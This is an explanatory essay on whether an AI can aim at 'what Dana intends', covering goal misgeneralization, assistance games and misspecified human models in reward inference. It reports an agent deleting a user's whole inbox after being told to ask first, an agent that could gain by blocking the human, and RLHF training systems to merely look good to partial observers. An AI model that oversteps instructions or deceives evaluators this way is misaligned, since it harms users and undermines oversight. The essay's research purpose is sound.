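# Pointer goals: can an AI aim at what people intend, whatever that is?

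## The proxy objection and the reply that a goal can refer

A pointer goal names its content indirectly. For example, an AI system might aim at "whatever Dana intends". The phrase refers to Dana's intentions, and the system has to find out what they are. A fixed goal, such as "the inbox is empty", states its content directly. The idea of a pointer goal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. It is attractive because nobody has to write down in advance everything that the system's principals, the people whose intentions it should serve, would want in every situation.

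Developers train a neural network by choosing an objective function, which scores the network's outputs, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts its parameters until the scores are high. They do not write goals into the network directly, so their choice of objective does not settle whether the trained system has a goal of its own, or which one. According to the proxy objection, this procedure can only instil proxies, which are things that correlate with the intended goal in training but may not do so elsewhere.

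### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the objection its standard form. They consider a trained network that itself searches for plans scoring well on some internal objective, and they write the relation between training and that objective as two nested maximisations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\,(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta))$$

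Here θ is the network's parameters and π is its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. O_base is the objective the developers train on, and O_mesa is the objective inside the network. Training compares parameters by O_base alone, and O_mesa affects that comparison only through the policy it produces. Two internal objectives that produce the same actions in training therefore get the same score.

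Their example is a button and a lamp. In the training environment, pressing the button always turns the lamp on after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The developers reward the system when the lamp lights up. A system whose goal is as many button presses as possible and a system whose goal is as much lamp light as possible will both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could work out from the data that the reward must come from the lamp, because it arrives ten seconds after the press. But training selects on what the system does, and both systems do the same thing.

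In another of their examples, the training data do not show which goal is intended. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the data equally well. The two goals can be told apart only in a different maze, such as one with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Many goals fit the same training behaviour, but this does not show that training will produce a wrong one, so the objection needs more support. Part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument is that most systems that do well in training will have a wrong objective, because training cannot distinguish many wrong objectives from the right one. But learning algorithms have inductive biases, tendencies to settle on some solutions over others that score just as well, and those biases could favour the right goal. The better argument is that they often favour proxies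 because proxies take less computation to use. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Because children feel pain, they can learn to avoid stubbing their toes without having to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chances of reproducing twenty years later, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstration in a trained agent. It used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and there is no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still jumped and dodged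 competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

To find out whether the agent had learned "move right" or "go to the wall" instead, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". But the critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on those values. The trained system had therefore learned two different proxies in place of the coin.

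Success rates can hide this sort of failure. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves.

The problem is easy to fix in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents' behaviour improved greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere.

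Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when such a cure is reliable. A situation is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of true reward. Let such situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and let ε be the largest shortfall in reward that still counts as near-optimal in training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy is near-optimal in training, pursues the proxy perfectly once deployed, and falls short of the best attainable reward by more than βC. They propose letting an adversary choose the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that comes within ε of the best result against this adversary stays within ε of the optimum under any mix of situations.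 In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were better than standard training at preventing agents from pursuing proxies, though they still failed sometimes.

The guarantee assumes that trainers can put the agent into the distinguishing situations and can reliably reward the true goal there. Both are easy in the paper's example, cheese in a maze. When the goal is what a person intends, the reward is the hard part, because trainers must first know what the person intended.

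In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (June 2026) study an AI that answers questions, including questions about things its developers cannot observe. In one of their cases, the AI reports the weather, and the developers have readings for temperature, rain and wind but not for sunshine. The developers want honest answers, meaning answers that match what the AI believes. But answers that human evaluators would accept as true earn the same reward as long as the evaluators are right. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even when all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem does not estimate how often training would go wrong, and it leaves open strategies that also use information about what happens inside the network.

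### Clearing Dana's inbox

Suppose Dana tells an AI assistant to "clear my inbox". An assistant with the fixed goal "no unread messages" can achieve it in a second by marking everything as read or deleting everything. Dana would be furious either way. She wanted the assistant to answer her clients and stop the newsletters, and she had left her landlord's email unread to remind herself about it.

According to the proxy objection, if the unread count fell to zero in every practice inbox whenever Dana was satisfied, an assistant might learn to aim at the count instead of her satisfaction. The reply is that training need not instil any particular picture of a tidy inbox, because a goal can refer to whatever Dana intends. An assistant with that goal does not need to have seen a landlord's letter before. It looks for signs of what she wants, notices that she has reopened the letter four times and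 marked it unread each time, and changes its plan to leave the letter alone, while its goal stays the same.

Something close to this happened in early 2026. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that agents running on the OpenClaw software deleted the entire email inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told them to stop and ask for confirmation first. The same workflow had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one, by her account, the agent lost her original instruction. Nothing in the story shows that the agent had acquired an empty inbox as its goal, so it is poor evidence for the proxy objection. It is still a useful warning about the reply, because an agent that serves Dana's intention can act only on the evidence it still has of that intention.

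The word "pointer" comes from programming. A program can store a value, such as the number 7, or it can store the address in memory where the value is kept. If the value at that address changes, a program that looks it up there gets the new number, while a stored copy is out of date. An address can also be wrong, and the program may then read whatever is at that location without any sign of an error. The comparison fails in one important way, because a computer looks up an address exactly, but the assistant has to infer Dana's intention, which isn't stored in any memory cell.

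Philosophers have an older distinction for the same contrast. *De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* explains it with Jamal, who wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. On the *de re* reading, his desire is about a particular woman, whom he loves and thinks of as the prettiest. On the *de dicto* reading, he is a status-seeker who will be content only with the prettiest girl, whoever she turns out to be. If Jamal learns that he has overlooked someone prettier, he will change his plans only if he is the status-seeker. A pointer goal is a *de dicto* goal. An assistant that archives the landlord's letter because it has misread Dana is wrong about what its goal requires, but it still has the goal, and she can correct it with one sentence.

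### What a pointer goal consists of

"What Dana intends" sounds like a complete instruction. It leaves four things open, and designers or training have to settle all of them.

The most obvious question is whose intention counts. Dana's employer may own the mailbox and have rules about deleting client mail, and a colleague may be sitting at her keyboard. Even if only Dana's intention counts, what she wanted on Monday can differ from what she wants on Thursday.

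To infer Dana's intentions from evidence, the assistant also needs a human model, a set of assumptions about how those intentions produce the words and actions it observes. If it assumes that she leaves messages unread only when she does not care about them, it will misinterpret every message she has left unread as a reminder to herself. Whose intention to read and how to read it together make up the pointer. The referent is what the pointer actually picks out, which may differ from what the designers had in mind.

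A designer also has to decide whether to idealise the intention, which means serving the wish Dana would have if she knew the relevant facts instead of the wish she has. For example, she may want a long thread gone without knowing that it contains a signed contract. Finally, the goal needs a rule for what the assistant does when it is unsure what Dana intends. It could ask, act on its best guess, or take only steps she can undo, such as archiving instead of deleting. The assistant is useless if it asks about every newsletter, but if it never asks, it will sooner or later delete the contract.

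Proposals for pointer goals take two broad forms, and both require a good model of the person. In the first, a function turns the agent's model of Dana's aims, beliefs and moods into a goal to pursue. The simplest function is "Dana achieves her aims", which works poorly when her aims conflict, rest on a false belief or come out of a bad temper. More elaborate functions weigh what a person likes, wants and approves of separately. In the second form, the goal depends on what a person would say in a hypothetical scenario. A modest version asks whether Dana would approve if the assistant told her what it was about to do, while ambitious versions ask what people would want after long reflection. The two forms can give different results. Dana at eleven at night might approve the deletion of 4,000 messages without thinking, while a good model of her aims would show that she needs a dozen of them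 for her tax return. Both forms leave open the philosophical question of which function or scenario is right and the technical question of how to put it into code.

### Knowing what Dana wants and wanting it

Better AI does not remove the difficulty just by understanding what people intend. A capable assistant will know that "clear my inbox" does not mean "destroy my correspondence", but that knowledge is part of its picture of the world, and a system can use an accurate picture to pursue any goal. A con man, for example, can understand his victim's wishes very well and use that understanding to cheat him.

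Still, understanding a concept early gives a goal something to refer to. The CoinRun agent learned from pixels and had no concept of a coin before its training began. Developers first train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing, and *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that these models therefore need to grasp concepts like "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early. The essay grants that a model can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. Another problem is that a model with the concept "what Dana intends" presumably also has the concept "what Dana will be pleased with when she looks", and most of the time aiming at either would lead to the same actions.

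### Three verdicts on the reply

On the most favourable view, the pointer escapes the proxy objection. Training has to supply only the reference and Dana supplies the content, so it no longer matters which kinds of letter appeared in the practice inboxes. This holds only if something other than behaviour in training fixes the reference. A programmer might write it in, as in assistance games, which are formal models where a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows.

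A sceptic will say that the proxy objection applies equally to the pointer. If the assistant learns its pointer from Dana's reactions, then "what Dana intends", "what Dana will approve" and "what the person at the keyboard asks for" are competing candidates for the learned goal, just as the lamp and the button were. Friedl and colleagues' theorem concerns honest answers, not intentions, but its structure carries over. As long as Dana judges correctly, her feedback rewards serving her and satisfying her equally. Hubinger and colleagues also allow for a learned objective that points at the training objective without pointing at what the programmers intended.

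The remaining possibility is that the pointer makes the objection easier to answer. A crude measure that Hubinger and colleagues use gives one reason to think so. On this measure, training finds an objective more easily the fewer bits it takes to write down. There are 2ⁿ − 1 binary strings shorter than *n* bits, about a thousand for 10 bits and about a million for 20, so the number of easier rivals that training has to rule out grows exponentially with the length of the goal. A full list of Dana's preferences would be enormous, but "what Dana intends" might be short if the network can reuse a concept it already has. It would then have few enough rivals to test one by one. For example, a trainer could build an inbox where a careless Dana approves a result that she would reject if she opened the deleted folder, and reward the assistant for protecting her anyway. This works only where the trainer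 knows better than the careless Dana what she intended, and "what Dana will approve" may be just as short as "what Dana intends".

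## How assistance games make an agent serve a goal it must infer

In an assistance game, the designer writes the agent's objective to refer to the human's goal, so training does not have to produce that reference. The agent has to work out what the goal is while helping.

### From a pool of goals to a shared game

The idea began with agents that are uncertain about their own goal. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed giving an agent not one utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) but a pool of possible ones. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, he worried that ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent maximise its rewards, which can differ from what its designers value. Dewey's agent assigns each function a probability based on its interactions so far, then maximises the average of the functions weighted by those probabilities. Its designers still have to decide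 which experiences count as evidence for which function.

Alan Fern and colleagues (2014) described hidden-goal decision processes, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot see. The assistant infers the goal from the person's actions and treats the person as part of the environment. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead made the person a second player, who can choose her actions with the assistant in mind.

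Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that she behaves optimally or nearly so. An agent that adopted the inferred function as its own would apply it to itself instead of to her. After watching someone make coffee every morning, for example, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the agent a pointer goal, the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

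Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, condensed the approach into three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. The principles don't specify how to infer a person's preferences from her behaviour, which is what the human model is for.

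### The game and its rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a list of ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of states the world can be in. A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the agent (R is for "robot"), and T gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions. Θ is the set of candidate goals, and θ is the one the human has. (The earlier formula about training used θ for a network's parameters.) R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that the human and the agent both receive, P₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count.

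At the start, chance draws a state and a goal from P₀. The human sees both, while the agent sees only the state, though both players know P₀. At each step they act, see each other's actions and earn the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

In the 2016 version, the players move at the same time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the agent responds, which makes the game easier to follow.

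Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each candidate goal. The agent therefore does not have to remember everything the human has done.

### One round in Dana's inbox

Suppose the assistant considers only two intentions, "answer what matters" and "delete everything", and gives each a probability of one half. Dana opens a message from a client and answers it herself, though she could have deleted it. If she wants to answer what matters, answering earns 1 and deleting earns 0. If she wants to delete everything, the rewards are reversed.

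To learn from this, the assistant needs to know how likely each intention was to lead to a reply. A common assumption is the exponential choice rule, under which people usually choose the better action but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, r(a';\theta))}$$

Here r(a; θ) is the reward that action a earns under goal θ, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. With β = 2, someone who wants to answer what matters replies with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, while someone who wants everything gone replies with probability of about 0.12.

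The assistant then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its old belief b in each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

For "answer what matters", this gives (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5), or about 0.88. A second reply multiplies the odds by e² again, to about 55 to 1, and the belief rises to about 0.98.

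Finally, the assistant chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose its rewards are on the same scale as Dana's. After her first reply, the expected reward is 0.88 for drafting an answer to the next client and 0.12 for deleting the message, so the assistant drafts an answer.

The stakes are rarely this even in practice. Suppose Dana had deleted two messages by hand, so that the assistant gave "delete everything" a probability of about 0.982. Suppose also that emptying the inbox earns 1 if she wants that and −100 if she does not. The expected reward for emptying it is still about −0.8, so the assistant should leave the inbox alone, which earns 0. After a third deletion, the expected reward rises to about +0.75, and the assistant would empty the inbox. Researchers have used similar arithmetic in the off-switch game to study when an agent would let a person switch it off. A full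 solution also counts rewards from later steps, so the assistant may ask Dana a question just for the information.

### Why the human has reason to teach

Dana's reward depends on what the assistant does next, so she benefits from teaching it what she wants, even if teaching isn't part of her objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in a small game about making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

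If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone would conclude from two staples that she prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

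This is a problem for methods that treat every action as the best way to do the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in simulation, using a robot that watched a demonstrator in a grid world and had to infer where the rewards were. In one example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while an instructive demonstrator visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the result shows that people have reason to demonstrate instructively, but not whether they do.

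The robot also did best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. It learns nothing from what she does if it expects her to behave randomly. If it expects perfection, it would expect exactly the same path for many goals, so she has no way to show which one is hers.

For years, assistance games were hard to use because they required too much computation. An agent planning in one has to consider how each possible action would change its belief and what it would do then, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor by exploiting the fact that the human already knows everything in the game. Their method also doesn't require assuming that the human is rational. It let them solve larger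 problems, in which the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

### AssistanceZero and 10^400 houses

Even so, experiments before 2025 used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, a block-building video game. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house to be built. There are about 10^400 possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are unavailable at any given moment. The players earn 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

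Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it failed. They think this was because it had to learn to guess which house the human wanted and to act on that guess at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, with an extra incentive for correct ones. The researchers warn that training with this reward is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by keeping the human from acting.

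AssistanceZero separates guessing the human's goal from choosing its own actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and estimate their reward, and the network learns from the results.

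The method also needs a simulated human to train with, and the researchers compared eight. One, which approximated the exponential choice rule, predicted real people's actions badly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as the best imitator and built at about human speed. The model's data came from 18 building sessions by five people.

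| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

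The fine-tuned imitator learned to predict builders' actions and then to copy an expert assistant, which corresponds to an early stage in training a chatbot. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained that way, because they found the method hard to apply to single moves in this game.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built several blocks in the wrong place and a participant broke one or two, it removed the rest.

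This is good evidence that an agent can infer a detailed goal from someone's actions, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But the participants were working from a blueprint, while Dana has none for a tidy inbox and may not have decided what to do with half the messages in it.

### What two proofs from July 2026 add

Lazarski and Fisac begin with a case in which ordinary inference fails however rational the human is. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The target shape has either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. The human wants both at the side and puts her block there. Someone who wanted the other shape might have done the same, since the blocks can be placed in either order. If the robot gave her true goal probability b before her move, that probability is at most 2b/(1 + b) afterward. A probability of 0.2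 rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put her own block on top, that would have spoiled her shape too. Whenever b is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the shape she wants.

They propose a robot that expects the human to anticipate its reaction. A human who wanted a block on top would do best to put it there herself, because even a naive robot would then understand her, while a block at the side could mislead it. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the other shape. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in her true goal goes to 1 from any starting value above zero.

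Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of mutual reasoning solves the whole game if every candidate goal has its own signalling actions and the human loses nothing by signalling. The computing time is then proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. They call the robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any candidate goal, which is a narrower sense than letting her correct it or shut it down in general.

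The theorem depends heavily on the human being perfectly rational. In their formulas, with a prior belief of 0.2 and the naive robot's own β set to 1, a human with β = 2 raises the belief only to about 0.42, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. A human with β = 5 raises it to about 0.71. They checked the method by calculation in the block example and did not test it with people.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and must develop a common language. In each round the human acts on a preference, which may be new. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. With just ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, too many to try. The paper's learning algorithms run in reasonable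 time and, over many rounds, guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned.

It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An assistant that sees only the human's actions can have at most one response to each action. Choosing the responses that together suit the most preferences is as hard as the well-known problem of covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and the share will be higher in many games.

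This guarantee requires both players to follow suitable learning algorithms, which Dana will not do while she reads her mail. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. If an adversary could choose them in response to play, any pair of learners would keep losing a fixed share of the reward forever in some games. The assistant also has to see the true reward after every round. In Dana's case, that number would probably have to come from her own ratings, and the assistant cannot tell from those what she intends and what she will merely approve.

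### What the designer still has to fix

An assistance game answers the proxy objection for the top-level goal, because the designer specifies that goal. The designer can leave θ open for the assistant to infer from Dana's actions. But the assistant cannot learn anything from those actions until someone has chosen the candidate goals, the prior and the human model.

The list of candidate intentions matters most, because an intention left off it has a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. In the inbox example, Dana wants the landlord's letter left alone, but neither candidate allows for that. After two replies the assistant is 98% sure of "answer what matters", so it may well answer the landlord. The prior and β affect how much evidence the assistant needs. If "answer what matters" had started at 0.01, two replies would have raised it only to 0.36. With β = 1 and even priors,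 they would have raised it to 0.88 instead of 0.98. A mistaken model of the human can slow the learning down or, worse, make the evidence favour the wrong intention. The designer must also specify whose actions count. Otherwise, if a colleague deletes messages at Dana's keyboard, the assistant will treat that as evidence about Dana.

A designer can make the list longer, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. But then more goals fit the same actions, and the choice between them depends more on the prior and the human model. This is the same difficulty as in the proxy objection about training, except that the behaviour is now Dana's. The agent is still better placed than a training process that has settled on one goal, because it can keep several possibilities open and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

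The objection also applies to any network that learns to play the game. AssistanceZero was trained on rewards in simulation, and it may have learned behavior that works only for houses like those in its training set. However, unlike Dana's trainers, the researchers had chosen the simulated human's goal themselves, so they could reward the assistant for serving that goal even where the human made mistakes.

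Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending this advantage to chatbots. Written task descriptions would serve as the candidate goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain little by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would check its work against the description. But it would be learning from goals that someone had thought to write down and from a language model's imitation of users.

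## How errors in the model of the human mislead the inference

The assistant can learn what Dana wants from her clicks only if it assumes something about how she acts on her wishes. The exponential choice rule is one such assumption. If the assistant has no other model of human behaviour, it cannot learn from what Dana does that the rule is false. A pointer goal can leave open what Dana wants, but the assistant still infers it using a fixed assumption about how she chooses.

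### Ten messages before a train

Ten client messages are waiting, and Dana wants all of them answered. But she has a train to catch, so she answers three and deletes the other seven to get them off her screen. The assistant considers the same two intentions as before, "answer what matters" and "delete everything", gives each a probability of one half, and assumes β = 2. Each deletion multiplies the odds of "delete everything" by e², and each reply divides them by e²:

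$$\frac{P(\text{delete everything} \mid \text{her actions})}{P(\text{answer what matters} \mid \text{her actions})} = e^{2(7-3)} = e^8 \approx 2981$$

The assistant is now more than 99.9% sure of the wrong intention. With the same stakes as before (1 or −100), the expected reward for emptying the inbox is about +0.97, so the assistant deletes everything else. It may dismiss Dana's protests as another slip.

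A different β would not help. If the assistant estimated β from the same ten messages, the best fit would be about 0.85, and the odds would still be about 30 to 1 for "delete everything". The rule always makes the better action more likely, so it implies that someone who deletes more often than she replies prefers deleting.

More data makes this worse. If Dana is always in a hurry and keeps deleting 70% of such messages, every ten messages multiply the odds by roughly another 2,981. This is a case of misspecification, in which the truth lies outside the assumptions the agent reasons with. One hypothesis predicts that she will delete 88% of messages and the other predicts 12%, so both are wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. In the long run, the belief settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from her actual behaviour, a measure of how badly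 predictions fit the observed frequencies:

$$D(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a q(a) \ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a \mid \theta)}$$

Here q(a) is how often she really takes action a, and p(a | θ) is how often she would take it under goal θ according to the human model. The divergence is about 0.12 for "delete everything" and 0.92 for "answer what matters".

A careful designer could have the assistant check whether even the better hypothesis fits, and after a few hundred messages the gap between 70% and 88% would be obvious. But this check can fail if the list of goals is longer and includes, for example, "slightly prefers deleting", under which a deletion earns 0.42 more than a reply. With β = 2, that goal predicts 70% deletions, so it would pass every test of fit despite being wrong about Dana.

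The assistant needs a more accurate model of how Dana behaves when she is rushed. Suppose it knows that she deletes 70% of messages when she is rushed and wants her mail answered, while someone who wants everything gone deletes 88%. The same ten messages then favour "answer what matters" by about 3 to 1.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the term "proxy" for a reward function inferred from people's choices through a model of how they choose. The term fits the inbox case, where the assistant's top-level goal still refers to what Dana wants, but in practice the assistant pursues whatever it infers from her clicks using the choice rule.

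### Which errors the standard models survive

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods use one of three human models. The optimality model assumes that people always choose a best action. The exponential choice rule allows for slips, and the maximum causal entropy model assumes that people give up some reward to keep their actions random. All three are simplifications, and researchers can distinguish human data from data the models generate.

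In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each human model before the inference fails. They assume unlimited data and a learner that chooses a reward function which, under its human model, would produce exactly the behaviour it saw. They count the inference as successful if the inferred reward is certain to have the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter test, to rank all policies in the same order.

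| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Exponential choice rule | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The exponential rule therefore tolerates much more error than the optimality model. Its guarantee holds even if Dana makes many more mistakes than the rule predicts, or makes strange ones, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. When she hurries, she does not do this, so the guarantee no longer applies.

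Skalse and Abate also found that almost every natural human model fails if it is wrong about the discount rate, which sets how heavily a person counts later rewards. Suppose Dana does a task worth 1 today instead of one worth 1.5 tomorrow, because she counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value. An assistant that assumes she counts them at 90% will conclude that tomorrow's task is worth at most 1.11 to her. If she later chooses between that task and one worth 1.3 on the same day, the assistant will wrongly recommend the one worth 1.3.

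The same is true of mistakes about what actions lead to. If the assistant believes that the archive button erases messages after a month, it will assume she wanted every archived message erased. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a reason to expect this problem in new models of the human too. Most models predict the same behavior when the reward function changes in a way that leaves each action's expected reward the same, but which changes do that depends on what the actions lead to.

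These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible goal, but they do not show how often the inference goes wrong. Any difference in the best policies, however small, also counts as a failure in them. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true one in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They used a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

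### Options the person never had

An assistant may understand how Dana chooses and still be wrong about which options she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if Dana's phone offers only "reply" and "delete", an assistant that thinks she could have archived a message she deleted will infer that she preferred deleting it to archiving it.

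Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot has the wrong list of a person's options. In simulated grid worlds, a person demonstrated a route and the robot inferred how she felt about lava and about long routes. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew her real options. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the wrong list often did not change what the robot did. Average regret was 0.23 when the list contained all her real options plus a better one that she did not have. It was 2.06 when the list contained a better option but also left out some of her real ones, and in the worst case it was 24.7.

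In one of these cases, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options left out the other route and included shorter ones that crossed less lava. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot concluded that she wanted long routes and a lot of lava.

Some mistakes cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same option from either of two lists and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. They suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. Freedman and colleagues also used mostly random lists, while real people overlook options for systematic reasons.

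### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happened

People who rate an AI's work often see only the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of outcomes, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and developers train the system on that reward. If the people see everything and choose by the exponential rule, enough comparisons reveal the total reward of every course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

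Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when they see less. In their model, a person who sees only part of what happened judges it by the average value of everything she thinks may have happened:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here s is what really happened, O(s) is what she saw of it, and B is the probability she then assigns to each possible course of events s′. G is the true total reward. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the system to produce whatever looks good to her.

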